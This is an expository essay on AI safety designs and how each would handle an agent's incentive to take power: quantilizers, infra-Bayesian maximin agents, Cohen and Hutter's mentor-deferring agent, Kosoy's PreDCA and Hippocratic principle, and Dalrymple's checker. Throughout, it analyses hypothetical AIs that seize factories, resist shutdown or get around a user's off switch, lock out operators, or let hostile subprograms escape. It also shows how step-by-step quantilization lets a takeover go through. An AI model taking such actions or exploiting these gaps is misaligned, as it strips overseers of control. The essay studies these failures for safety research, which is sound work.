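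Without the monotonicity principle, the agent considering a takeover counts the suffering it would cause, so it holds back to avoid a net loss of 0.4. But it may also take control to prevent suffering. If its hypothesis lets Murphy cause suffering worth −0.7 when the agent leaves people alone, but not after a takeover, the agent takes over because −0.4 is better than −0.7.

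## Can Murphy's options be chosen so that the agent holds back?

The agent that takes over to prevent suffering does so because, under its hypothesis, Murphy can do more harm if the agent leaves people alone than if it takes over. A designer could instead choose a hypothesis under which Murphy can do little harm while the agent acts much as people normally do, but much more once it acts differently. The same maximin rule would then favour restraint. Two existing designs work roughly like this, although neither began as an application of infra-Bayesianism.

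### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The agent's utility function leaves out something its operators care about, and that omission may matter more the harder the agent optimises.

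A *quantilizer* optimises less. Its designers supply a trusted base distribution over actions, such as a model of what people do in the same job. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping the base distribution's relative odds within that fraction. It imitates the base distribution when *q* is 1 and gets closer to always picking the best action in that distribution as *q* approaches 0.

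Suppose an agent needs a part and has three plans. The last two columns show how often a quantilizer chooses each of them:

| Plan | Base probability | Utility | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the supplier | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also order from a second supplier | 0.099 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Take over the factory | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A maximiser takes over the factory, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so 1% of the time. The quantilizer's expected utility is 0.702, compared with about 0.52 for imitation and 0.9 for the maximiser.

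The guarantee comes from the fact that a quantilizer never multiplies an action's base probability by more than 1/*q*. Write *p*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*, Q(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability, and *c*(*a*) for any cost, never negative, that the utility function leaves out. Then

> expected cost = Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*]*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected cost under the base distribution).

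If the base distribution's expected cost is at most 1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.01, that is 100 times the base distribution's limit. The designers don't have to know the cost function, and the bound still holds if Murphy chooses it after learning Q.

No other policy with the same guarantee achieves more utility than a quantilizer. If a policy gave some action *a* a probability above *p*(*a*)/*q*, Murphy could set that action's cost at 1/*p*(*a*) and every other cost at zero. The expected cost would then be exactly 1 under the base distribution but more than 1/*q* under the policy, which would break the guarantee. Each action's probability is therefore capped at *p*(*a*)/*q*. The best policy under those caps gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

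Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument covers quantilizers, so most rearrangements of a utility function may still push a quantilizer towards the larger set of outcomes. But the cap on the probability of an action holds for every utility function. If people doing the job would attempt a takeover once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 attempts it at most once in 10,000, however badly its designers specified its goal.

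### Letting Murphy choose the cost

Kosoy rewrote Taylor's problem as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a distribution over actions, and Murphy picks a cost function whose expected value under the base distribution is at most 1. The agent receives its utility minus η times the cost, where η sets how much the hidden cost matters. Murphy does best by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, so

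> guaranteed value = expected utility − η × (largest factor by which the agent raises any base probability).

In the example, imitation guarantees about 0.52 − η, quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 guarantees 0.702 − 10η, and taking over for certain guarantees 0.9 − 1,000η. The maximin agent therefore imitates if η is above about 0.02, quantilizes if it is between 0.0002 and 0.02, and takes over the factory if it is below 0.0002. The agent uses the same decision rule in all three cases, and only the size of the cost that Murphy can hide differs.

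Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* derives quantilization as a special case of planning against Murphy and extends it, crediting Taylor and Kosoy with the original result. An *infrafunction* keeps the distribution fixed and gives Murphy a set of utility functions from which to pick the worst, whereas a credal set fixes the utility function and leaves the distribution open. Suppose the set contains every function whose average distance from the stated utility, weighted by the base distribution, is at most ε. The agent then trusts its stated utility for actions that are common under the base distribution, but allows for enormous errors on actions that are very rare under it. Its best response is to discard every action whose stated utility falls below some threshold and draw from what remains of the base distribution, which is what a quantilizer does.

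Measuring the error differently changes the agent's behaviour. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square error, the agent raises each action's probability in proportion to how far its utility exceeds the threshold. If the stated utility can be wrong by at most ε for any action the base distribution might produce, the agent picks the best of those actions, and in the example it takes over the factory. So assuming a firm limit on the size of hidden harms removes the restraint, even though that assumption sounds more reassuring.

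Appel's derivation also answers an objection to safety schemes that rely on randomness. An ordinary maximiser gains nothing by sometimes choosing worse actions, so it would remove the randomness if it could rewrite itself. With a suitable infrafunction, randomising is the best available policy, so the agent has no reason to remove it. Appel proves that the agent never expects to do better by adopting a different goal, provided its update rule records how well each utility function fares in other branches (much as *b* does).

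However, Murphy must not be able to predict or control the quantilizer's random draw. Suppose that ordering from a second supplier covers 99 detailed plans, each with a base probability of 0.001. If Murphy has to assign the hidden cost without knowing which plan will be drawn, he can lower the quantilizer's guarantee by 10η. If he can predict or control the draw, he can put the whole cost on the plan that is drawn and lower the guarantee by 1,000η. Infra-Bayesian agents don't normally trust their random number generators, so the hypothesis would have to specify that Murphy can't predict or control this one.

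One commenter on Appel's post thought most of the difficulty was hidden in the derivation's limit on the error. Many plans that score extremely well involve building another optimiser, and a simple base distribution may not make such plans rare enough. The best 1% of actions could then be mainly ways to create an unrestrained maximiser. If so, the base distribution's expected cost is not small, and the guarantee holds but is too weak to be useful.

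### Many small steps

The guarantee weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and at each step people choose the necessary option half the time, for innocent reasons. The whole sequence then has a base probability of 1 in 1,024. An agent that quantilizes over complete plans with *q* = 0.5 has at most a 2 in 1,024 chance (about 0.2%) of carrying it out. An agent that quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.5, and ranks the options by how much they help with a takeover, always chooses the necessary one, so it is certain to take over.

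Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Another computer happens to record each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. Suppose the trades encode a hostile AI. Each trade had a base probability of 1/2, so if the hidden costs of separate trades added up, the whole sequence would count as at most twice as costly as random trading. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't lead to this outcome, presumably because the program would rank each trade by its profit, not by what the record encodes. She argues that judging costs one trade at a time can be very dangerous, because here almost all the cost comes from the combination.

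Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this problem but limits how much the agent can improve on people. With *q* = 0.01, it does about as well as someone who draws 100 plans from the base distribution and keeps the best, whether each plan covers an hour or a year. One critic described a quantilizer as a perfect optimiser that may only use strategies it can specify in log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is about 6.6 bits here. If a task needs a plan that people would find once in a billion attempts, this agent finds it at most once in ten million.

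Kosoy worked out an intermediate version for decision problems with finitely many states. She assumed the hidden cost attaches to the states the agent passes through and adds up over time. The penalty then depends on how much more (discounted) time the agent spends in any state than a trusted reference policy would. An algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the reference policy almost never reaches a state where the agent controls the factory, the penalty applies to that state however many harmless steps lead there. The share-trading program would still avoid the penalty unless each state included a record of past trades.

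Penalising unfamiliar states can also give the agent a reason to control what others do. If Murphy may make unfamiliar worlds as bad as he likes, the agent benefits from preventing anyone from bringing one about, for example by stopping people from introducing a new technology. The commenter who worried about optimisers noticed this too. Penalising only the agent's own unfamiliar policies would mostly avoid the problem, but the agent would then no longer judge the systems it builds by the worlds they lead to. The commenter thought a designer probably can't keep that judgement and also avoid the incentive to control others.

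### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent, which can defer to a human mentor, needs no base distribution. In effect, it forms a Knightian union of the world-models it finds most likely. The models in this union make the agent hold back, whereas the union used by an earlier agent made it burn every source of energy within reach.

For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its off switch, we can construct a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model of the world until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same until then. As long as the agent keeps the second model in its set, any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent therefore does something else, or defers to the mentor if every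 action has a worst case of zero.

If nobody has burned the energy before, the agent waits or asks the mentor even when the set also contains a model in which disaster strikes unless the agent burns it. This is because the doomed twin for that event makes burning worthless too. Murphy can threaten a novel act as effectively as inaction, whereas experience has already ruled out many of the models in which people's ordinary behaviour leads to disaster.

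Write β for the share of total probability that the agent's chosen models must exceed, and *w* for the prior probability of the doomed twin. Cohen and Hutter's theorem then says that

> the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

When *w* is small, β must be very close to 1 for the formula to guarantee anything. If *w* is one in a million, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the bound on the chance of failure, (1 − β)/*w*, is 50,000. To keep that bound to 1%, β would have to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period, which would make both the true model and its doomed twin more probable. If that raised *w* to 1 in 2,000, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

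With the same probability, causing the event is never useful to the agent for getting reward, by its own pessimistic estimate. If the event is a kind of takeover that nobody has ever carried out, this amounts to a proof that the agent has no control incentive. A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking in the same situation, provided the agent's models can represent which actions those are.

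Precedent limits which kinds of thing the agent does but not how often it does them, so the agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, while heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer would eventually become almost certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. Similarly, if the mentor sometimes takes control of other people's property for good reasons, the agent may learn to do it more often, for reasons of its own.

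The theorem requires the agent's models to include both the true model and its doomed twin. Cohen and Hutter include every model that stays within some limit on computing time and memory. If the true model is within that limit and the event is easy enough to detect, adding a check for the event to the true model produces a twin that is also within the limit. But nothing similar guarantees that the true model is included, and if it is missing, the proof has no doomed twin of it to use.

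When Appel and Kosoy published their founding post, Cohen commented that he and they had been thinking along similar lines. Kosoy read some of the paper and disagreed. She thought that Cohen was using pessimism to avoid traps while assuming realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism deals with nonrealizability and is, to a first approximation, separate from traps. Cohen accepted that his results assume realizability, but replied that his agent still chooses actions in a way that resembles infra-Bayesianism, so the two projects had proved very different things about similar objects. Kosoy agreed that both use maximin and that they might be merged somehow.

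Her later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, treats traps and nonrealizability as separate problems. It describes traps as a fault in the usual definition of a learning guarantee, because no agent could meet that definition. It describes nonrealizability as a possible fault in the agent's design. Restraint seems to require addressing both, since a takeover may be irreversible and its consequences may be too complex to model exactly.

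### Almost any guarantee

Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem in her exchange with Rohin Shah about why infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case. Suppose a designer writes a series of requirements, each stricter than the last. Each requirement sets a minimum expected utility for every possible environment, and the minimum can differ between environments. The designer wants the policy that satisfies the strictest achievable requirement. According to Kosoy, under mild assumptions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis always has that policy as its maximin policy. She concluded that virtually any guarantee one might want can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form.

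Suppose there are two possible environments. In the first, the supplier is unreliable, so waiting yields 0.2 and taking over the factory yields 0.4. In the second, a takeover backfires, so waiting yields 0.5 and taking over yields 0. A designer who asks for as much as possible in the first environment, and nothing in the second, gets an agent that takes over. A designer who asks for as much as possible in the second gets an agent that waits. A designer who wants the same minimum in both also gets an agent that waits, because waiting guarantees at least 0.2, while taking over could yield 0.

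If the theorem is correct, infra-Bayesianism by itself neither implies power-seeking nor excludes it. Anyone trying to show that maximin agents seek power would have to argue that designers will tend to choose guarantees that reward it. A designer also can't claim that an agent is safe just because it is infra-Bayesian.

The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to. Kosoy did not spell out its assumptions, and even if a suitable hypothesis exists, an agent may not be able to learn it or compute with it. The requirements concern only expected utility, so they can include a guarantee that people will keep control of the factory only if the utility function assigns value to that control. Taylor wanted to protect against the mistake of leaving such things out of the utility function.

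### What the designers have to supply

Each of these designs requires the designer to supply something else instead of the right goal. A quantilizer needs a base distribution with little hidden harm. A commenter on Appel's post asked how anyone could know that a base distribution was safe without sampling from it many times, including its most dangerous behaviour. Records of what people have done are a partial answer, since the world has already borne whatever harm those actions caused. But no such records exist for an AI system acting on a much larger scale, or in situations that no human has faced.

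In *When to Use Quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey examined which assumptions about hidden effects justify quantilizing. If actions may have unlimited hidden losses but no hidden gains, and the base distribution's average loss is limited, quantilizing gives the best guarantee (though the best *q* may be 1). If losses are limited but gains are not, either maximising or imitating does better than quantilizing. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

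This last case is plausible because ordinary actions can have enormous indirect consequences, good and bad. Suppose the hidden harm from people's actions averages 10 and the hidden benefit averages 11. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the average harm to 1,000 and lose all the benefit. Carey thought it unrealistic to rule out such effects for an AI doing fully general, autonomous work. For narrower tasks, he thought the assumption of hidden harm without hidden benefit might hold if doing slightly better than a human is enough, the demonstrations and stated goal together capture everything important, and the AI doesn't make rare, very large benefits less common. Whether any important task meets these conditions was a question he left to be settled by experiment.

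Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a mentor who won't cause the disasters its designers fear, a set of models that includes the truth, and a suitable β. They give no efficient algorithm for a powerful version of the agent and prove no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor. In the online announcement of the design, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform people. He wasn't sure how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety might require.

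The infra-Bayesian agent in the 2026 experiments similarly lost points by being cautious, but only a fraction of a point per round. A company that chose a cautious agent over a bolder one might lose most of its reason for using AI at all, and would then be tempted to lower β or *q* until the guarantee meant little.

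## How do alignment proposals built on infra-Bayesian agents deal with power?

Companies would be less tempted to weaken a safeguard if it only slightly reduced their AI's ability. Kosoy claims this advantage for Computational Superimitation, her informal protocol in which an AI infers its user's goals and pursues them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she writes that the AI would work directly towards goals in the world, with no constraints on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact. It has no cap like a quantilizer's and no mentor to consult, so it would take control of something if that best served the user's goals.

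Kosoy wants so few limits because she expects that protecting people from an unaligned AI that plans well will take an aligned AI that also plans well. An AI would need a lot of power to stop others from running dangerous systems. The protocol therefore doesn't try to weaken the AI's control incentive, and relies on the AI having the right goal.

The name comes from *superimitation*, in which one agent receives another's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. Given a poor chess player's policy, a superimitator would work out that the player was trying to win and would find better moves, rather than copy the player's mistakes. Its advantage could come from better sensors, but Kosoy prefers to give it faster computing hardware, because an AI that surpassed its user only in what it could see and do might not be able to compete with other AIs.

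### From hypotheses to a goal

The AI's hypotheses are those of infra-Bayesian physicalism, so each one determines which programs are running. The AI's goal comes from four steps, the first three of which apply to each hypothesis separately:

1. Find all the agents in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. Work out which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
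3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, counting under each one the utility of the user found there.

These steps only define what the AI should optimise. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm could approximate the result without going through every hypothesis, but nobody knows yet what that algorithm would look like.

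A program counts as an agent if it pursues some goal well and the goal is reasonably simple. Without the simplicity requirement, everything would qualify, since even a rock achieves the goal of behaving exactly like that rock. Kosoy's measure of agency is therefore the program's success at a goal minus the length of the description of the goal and the beliefs that go with it. Suppose a gardener waters her tomatoes in dry spells and covers them on frosty nights. If about one in a million randomly drawn programs would keep the tomatoes alive as well as she does, her success counts for 20 bits. If the goal takes 8 bits to describe, she scores 12. The goal of making exactly the movements she makes might be much harder to achieve by chance, at 50 bits, but it also takes about 50 bits to describe, so it scores roughly zero.

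One reader pointed out that a short program that searches through every possible plan could be an extremely capable agent and still score low, because its short description limits its score. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version of the measure as a toy model. A realistic version would have to account for how much computation a program needs.

The AI identifies its user as the agent with which it has the closest causal connection. Kosoy imagines the AI waking up in a room with its user, who can see everything it prints on a screen while it watches her through a camera. The two affect each other within moments, which is true of no other agent early in the AI's life. One test for such a connection is to imagine one agent acting at random and measure how much the other's observations would reveal about those actions. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents, or the result could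 resemble the film *The Fly*, in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect that got inside.

The simplest version has a single user, and Kosoy leaves groups as "an exercise to the reader". This is a large gap, because if the user wants to rule over other people, an AI that has identified her goals perfectly will help her do it. Other people keep their power only as far as she wants them to. Kosoy speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. PreDCA, the earliest version of the protocol, combined the goals of all the humans who could have prevented the AI from existing.

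The AI may also be unsure which goals its user has. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to hypotheses under which she would like it to take over the supplier's factory, and 40% to hypotheses under which she would hate that. A takeover is worth 1 to the eager user and 0 to the reluctant one, while leaving the factory alone is worth 0.5 and 0.7 to them respectively. Taking over then has an expected utility of 0.6, and leaving the factory alone has 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. The AI therefore takes over, despite believing there is a 40% chance that its user would hate the result. The decision also depends on how the designers put different people's utilities on a common scale. If they raised the reluctant user's figures by 10%, leaving the factory alone would have an expected utility of 0.608, and the AI would choose that instead.

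Kosoy suggests an optional further step in which the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and bargains on behalf of all of them. It would use *Nash bargaining*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Possible users can trade because each may care about what happens if another's hypothesis is true. Without a deal, they get the policy the AI has already chosen. That policy is a takeover, which the reluctant user can avoid only if the eager user gains something in return.

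### A goal taken from the past

Many ways of teaching an AI what people want would give it a reason to interfere with those people. If the AI's success depends on what its user wants or reports, it could succeed by persuading or drugging her into wanting something easy. Kosoy's protocol treats the user as a program, identifies when the AI begins to influence her, and infers her goals only from the program as it was before then. The AI can't change that earlier program, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants or reports later.

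The AI would still have plenty to learn from, because a program determines what an agent would do even in situations that never arise. This matters for inferring how a user feels about power. Suppose she buys parts from the supplier, which is worth 0.5 to her, and never tries to seize the factory. If a failed attempt is worth 0 and she has only a 1% chance of success, she would buy the parts even if a successful seizure were worth 1 to her. The AI can therefore learn almost nothing from her behaviour so far about how much she values seizing the factory. An AI with a 90% chance of success would need to know this, because it should make the attempt if success is worth more than about 0.56 to her. If it can work out that she would buy the parts even if she were sure of a 90% chance, it can conclude that success is worth less than 0.56 to her.

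It is uncertain whether an agent's policy always reveals enough to identify its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's policy is the best one for two different utility functions, those functions must be nearly the same. A reader noticed that lowering the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes leaves its best policy unchanged. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and proposed looking for a corrected version.

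Some critics object that humans have no utility functions to infer. Kosoy replies that it makes no sense to call an AI aligned or safe unless people have reasonably definite values, so anyone trying to align an AI has already accepted that people have utility functions, at least approximately. She compares this approximation to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison works well for familiar choices but is less reassuring for those open to a very powerful AI, where two utility functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well might rank entirely different worlds highest.

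Relying on the past gives the AI another reason to interfere. If the user objects to a plan that her inferred utility function favours, the AI gains by getting around her objection. Her reaching for the off switch matters to the AI only as evidence of what she wanted earlier, or because she valued being able to switch it off. As in the off-switch game, the more confident the AI is about her goal, the less such evidence affects it.

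A user who wants the final say could be safe in principle, since her utility function would include that wish, but the wish would need enough weight. The maximin agent in the greenhouse would have given up as much as 0.6 utility to prevent shutdown, so it would comply only if obeying were worth at least 0.6. Once an AI built on PreDCA is confident that it has identified the right people, it defers to them only as much as their inferred utility function requires. Kosoy listed this "incorrigibility" among PreDCA's weaknesses, but thought that good interpretability tools, which let researchers inspect an AI's reasoning, could reduce the problem.

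### Hypotheses that contain hostile agents

An AI with the right procedure for finding its user could still be wrong about the universe it is in. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described what Kosoy calls an *acausal attack*. If an AI's hypotheses have to explain its own observations, the hypothesis that someone is simulating its viewpoint might be simpler than one that describes all of physics and the AI's location. An AI that believes this may act as the supposed simulators would want, perhaps by seizing power for agents who don't exist. In Kosoy's protocol, it might also mistake a simulator for its user.

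PreDCA dealt with this by looking for the AI's *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. These include its programmers and perhaps animals, such as a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. If the AI is in a simulation, they also include whoever is running it. The AI would discard any hypothesis in which a precursor was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

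This filter needs a way to recognise humans. Kosoy suggested a rough model based on neuroscience but had no concrete plan for building one. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that such a model would probably not help much, because there are so many possible attackers that the model would have to be very precise. It also warns that the way the protocol treats computations conflicts with many people's ethical intuitions, which could distort the utility functions the protocol infers. For example, a user might think that two identical happy lives are better than one, but infra-Bayesian physicalism cannot represent this preference.

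Kosoy later hoped to do without the filter. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose Alice suspects that simulators have recreated her point of view. She sees Bob often, so the simulators must have recreated him too. If Bob reasons as a physicalist, he should expect to find himself in that simulation as much as she does. Similarly, the AI would accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user would also accept it given the same evidence and enough computing power.

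One objection is that the simulators could deceive the AI with a crude copy of the user that the user wouldn't recognise as herself. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be so good that the AI couldn't tell it from the user, and that designers could let the AI count crude copies as the user. The conjecture also applies only if the user reasons like a physicalist agent, and Kosoy considers it unclear whether she does.

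A reader asked whether a hostile optimiser could arise inside the procedure that revises the AI's hypotheses, where checking the hypotheses wouldn't reveal it. Kosoy answered that the AI would run an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis. This is a fair answer for the design she has in mind, but it depends on a theorem nobody has yet proved for this kind of AI.

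A program the AI runs to answer a question might also contain a hostile agent that could exploit a hardware flaw and escape. If the AI's hypotheses let Murphy attach a disaster to any computation, the AI would be reluctant to compute anything, but if they rule out side effects altogether, it will be overconfident that programs are safe to run. Kosoy hopes to find a prior between these extremes, under which the great majority of programs are harmless, and expects this to be easier the more secure the hardware is.

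### What the guarantee would say

Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. A rational user would choose to run an AI that met this criterion, because she can only decide using her own beliefs. The AI's beliefs can still become more accurate than hers, because it can start with her beliefs, see far more evidence than she does, and reach the conclusions she would have reached with the same evidence.

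The AI's prior will probably not match the user's exactly. Kosoy expects the difference not to matter where the AI can learn from its mistakes, but it may matter when there are traps. In the hallway with two locking doors, an AI that thought the good room was 60% likely to be on the left would go left, but a user who thought this only 40% likely would have wanted it to go right. An attempt to take power could easily be irreversible in the same way, so an AI that completely shared its user's goals might still stake everything on a gamble she would have refused. Kosoy hopes that such differences won't be critical, and suggests that the protocol could make more use of the user's inferred prior if they are.

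The guarantee is still a conjecture about a design that doesn't yet exist in mathematical form. Kosoy plans first to solve the foundational problems in her agenda, including nonrealizability and the limits on an agent's computing power. Researchers would then turn the informal protocol into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and later into a model that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped for a hundred years. Before attempting a real system, they would also need answers from outside computer science, for example about the human brain. In 2023 Kosoy placed the protocol at the informal stage. Ogren's proposal for removing the monotonicity principle has since helped, because an AI that ignored bad events could not fully serve a user who wanted to prevent them.

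### Why not build an AI that accepts correction?

*Corrigibility* usually means that an AI doesn't resist its designers' attempts to modify it or switch it off. Kosoy disagrees that an AI with this property would be safer than one that depends entirely on having the right goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes corrigibility as not an especially natural concept, which makes it hard to formalise and therefore to build.

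She has also argued that the usual case for corrigibility is close to paradoxical. Designers want to be able to correct an AI in case they made a mistake that left it unaligned. But if they could make that mistake, they could also make one that left it incorrigible. To avoid this regress, they have to assume that some parts of the design are free of mistakes, and corrigibility has a clear meaning only once they specify which parts. Corrigibility also isn't sufficient for safety, since a corrigible AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed it needed correcting.

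A reader replied that supporters of corrigibility imagine a situation where designers know how to secure a few simple properties but not yet what full alignment requires. That seems a reasonable hope, because "don't disable this switch" is much shorter than a description of everything a person values. But to secure just this one property in a maximin agent like the one in the greenhouse, designers would still have to get the agent's hypotheses about the operators right or make obedience a separate rule.

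### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy does think some weaker forms of corrigibility might be feasible, and she has proposed one. Her *Hippocratic principle* requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Someone who ran such an AI instead of continuing to look for a better design would expect to lose nothing by doing so.

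In the formal version, the AI considers many possible universes υ, weighted by its prior. Write V_user(υ, T) for the expected value of the situation at time T if the user carries on alone in universe υ, and V_AI(υ, T) for its expected value if the AI acts. Both values are from the user's point of view. The principle then requires that

> for every T, the average over υ of max[0, V_user(υ, T) − V_AI(υ, T)] ≤ ε,

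where ε is a small number and T can be any event that is sure to happen eventually, such as the end of the project.

The maximum with zero stops gains in one universe from making up for losses in another. Suppose a takeover would improve the user's situation by 0.5 in half of the universes and worsen it by 0.2 in the rest. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would go ahead because the average gain is 0.15. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the principle forbids the takeover for an AI with ε = 0.01. But the principle still averages the losses, so this AI could accept a 1% chance of the user losing everything.

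Because the condition holds for every T, the AI also can't put the user in a situation she would consider worse than the one she would otherwise have been in, even if that would lead to a better one later. This rules out many takeovers, but it may also rule out some useful plans that go through stages that look bad to her.

The AI can always satisfy the principle by letting the user act. To show that it could do better, Kosoy described a protocol in which the AI and the user share the same controls. The user keeps reporting her estimates of how likely she is to succeed or fail at a task, and when, if she continues alone. The AI might corrupt these reports, for instance by manipulating her. Kosoy counts any corruption as a failure of the task and assumes that the user's estimates are reliable while the user is uncorrupted.

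Suppose the user expects to fail eventually but puts the chance of failing today at 0.1%. Then her chance of becoming corrupted today, if she works alone, is at most 0.1%. The AI quantilizes over what she might do today, ranking the possibilities by the chance of success she would report this evening. With *q* = 0.1, this raises the chance of corruption to at most 1%. If she reports better prospects in the evening, the improvement is probably genuine, and the AI can repeat the process tomorrow, gradually steering her towards success.

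A 1% daily risk of corruption could add up to as much as 63% over a hundred days, compared with about 10% if she worked alone. The AI must therefore choose steps that each improve her prospects by more than the extra risk reduces them.

This protocol quantilizes one short step at a time, which is what made the ten-step takeover in the previous section certain. One reader raised a similar worry about an AI that wants to turn off the stars until the universe is colder, and finds a series of steps that humans don't consider frightening. Kosoy replied that the AI in her protocol has no distant goal of its own. At each step it aims only for the user's evaluation at the end of that step, so steps towards a takeover have no advantage unless they also raise the user's reported chance of success. The reader accepted this, but noted that the protocol then relies heavily on the user's reports.

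An AI that follows the Hippocratic principle also has little reason to resist being modified. It could resist only if it had strong grounds to believe that resisting would do no harm, and expecting a good result on average wouldn't be enough. In Kosoy's protocol, it would have to resist in a way that stayed close to what the user might have done herself and ended with the user reporting better prospects. Kosoy considers it quite unlikely that such a way exists. This property is weaker than a general willingness to accept correction, because it assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's behaviour and preferences. But Kosoy states that assumption openly, which she thinks most accounts of corrigibility fail to do.

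The principle makes an AI less capable. In chess, Kosoy expects such an AI to play much better than its user but worse than an AI that is free to play any move. She suggested that PreDCA could adopt the principle to avoid catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. But this would limit the methods PreDCA could use, and its makers would be tempted to raise ε, just as others might be tempted to lower *q*.

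### Acting on its own authority

Matolcsi, who used the torture and ice cream example to criticise infra-Bayesianism, also objects more generally to Kosoy's plans because he doesn't want anyone to build a "sovereign" AI, one that maximises some utility function on its own authority. He is still confused about questions such as whether copies of a person count, or how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. A sovereign AI would have to act on some answer to them, and nobody could overrule it if the answer was wrong.

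Kosoy replied that she is proposing directions for research, not calling for anyone to build a sovereign AI now on the first philosophical assumptions that came to her mind. She said the research might eventually produce enough confidence in the assumptions to make such an AI reasonable, but that the field is nowhere near that confident. If the research doesn't produce that confidence, she said, people will probably still have learned a lot.

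Kosoy's reply is about when to build a sovereign AI and doesn't answer part of Matolcsi's worry, which is whether anyone should build one. She returned to the subject after another critic hoped that she and Appel would not decide by themselves that they had specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. Speaking also for her research group, CORAL, she said that she does hope to build one based on Computational Superimitation or some successor to it. She would first want a much more developed theory, assumptions that researchers had reduced to a simple core and checked against physics and cognitive science, and tests on scaled-down models. She would also go ahead only if she could no longer wait for stronger evidence because others were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause. She would support a worldwide moratorium that applied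 to her own group.

The condition about other projects makes Kosoy's position easier to defend, since a risky aligned AI may be better than an unaligned one. It also means that competition could determine when the evidence is considered good enough. She refuses to wait for an academic consensus that she expects never to come, so a small group could make the decision for everyone. The AI's user would then hold a lot of power even if the protocol worked perfectly.

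### Checking each plan against the worst case

David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, proposed in 2022, uses Murphy to examine an AI's plans without making him part of the AI's goal. People and AI systems build an explicit model of the relevant part of the world, which human experts can read and criticise. They separately write down what counts as safe. An AI then proposes a policy, and a checking program tries to prove that, in the model, the policy meets the safety requirements.

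Dalrymple wanted the model to be infra-Bayesian, so that it could leave open whatever nobody knows. The checker must then show that a policy is safe under every distribution that the model permits. If *C*(π) is the credal set of what might happen under policy π, and δ is the greatest acceptable risk, the requirement is that

> the maximum, over all μ in *C*(π), of the probability of harm under μ ≤ δ.

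This applies the maximin rule only to safety. An AI can pursue any goal, as long as it uses a policy that passes. The AI can even help the checker find proofs, because a bad suggestion only wastes the checker's time and can't make it accept a false proof.

Suppose an AI manages an electricity grid and must keep the chance of a blackout on any day below 1% (the numbers in this example are invented). Under the model, that chance is between 0.2% and 0.6% if the human operators can override the AI, and between 0% and 2% if the AI locks them out. Only the plan that keeps the operators in control passes, because its worst case is below 1%.

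But if the model includes little information about how the operators behave, the range with an override might be 0.1% to 3%, while a well-understood automatic system that locks them out has a range of 0.2% to 0.4%. Then only the lockout passes. This is the same problem as with the unreliable supplier, and checking the plan doesn't solve it. Unless the requirements state that the operators must keep a working override, the checker will approve a plan that removes it.

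Dalrymple's proposal also limits the time over which the AI optimises, so a policy can succeed without securing lasting control. Like the greenhouse agent with a short horizon, such an AI has no reason to prevent damage that occurs after its time limit, so the safety requirements have to cover the state of the world at that limit.

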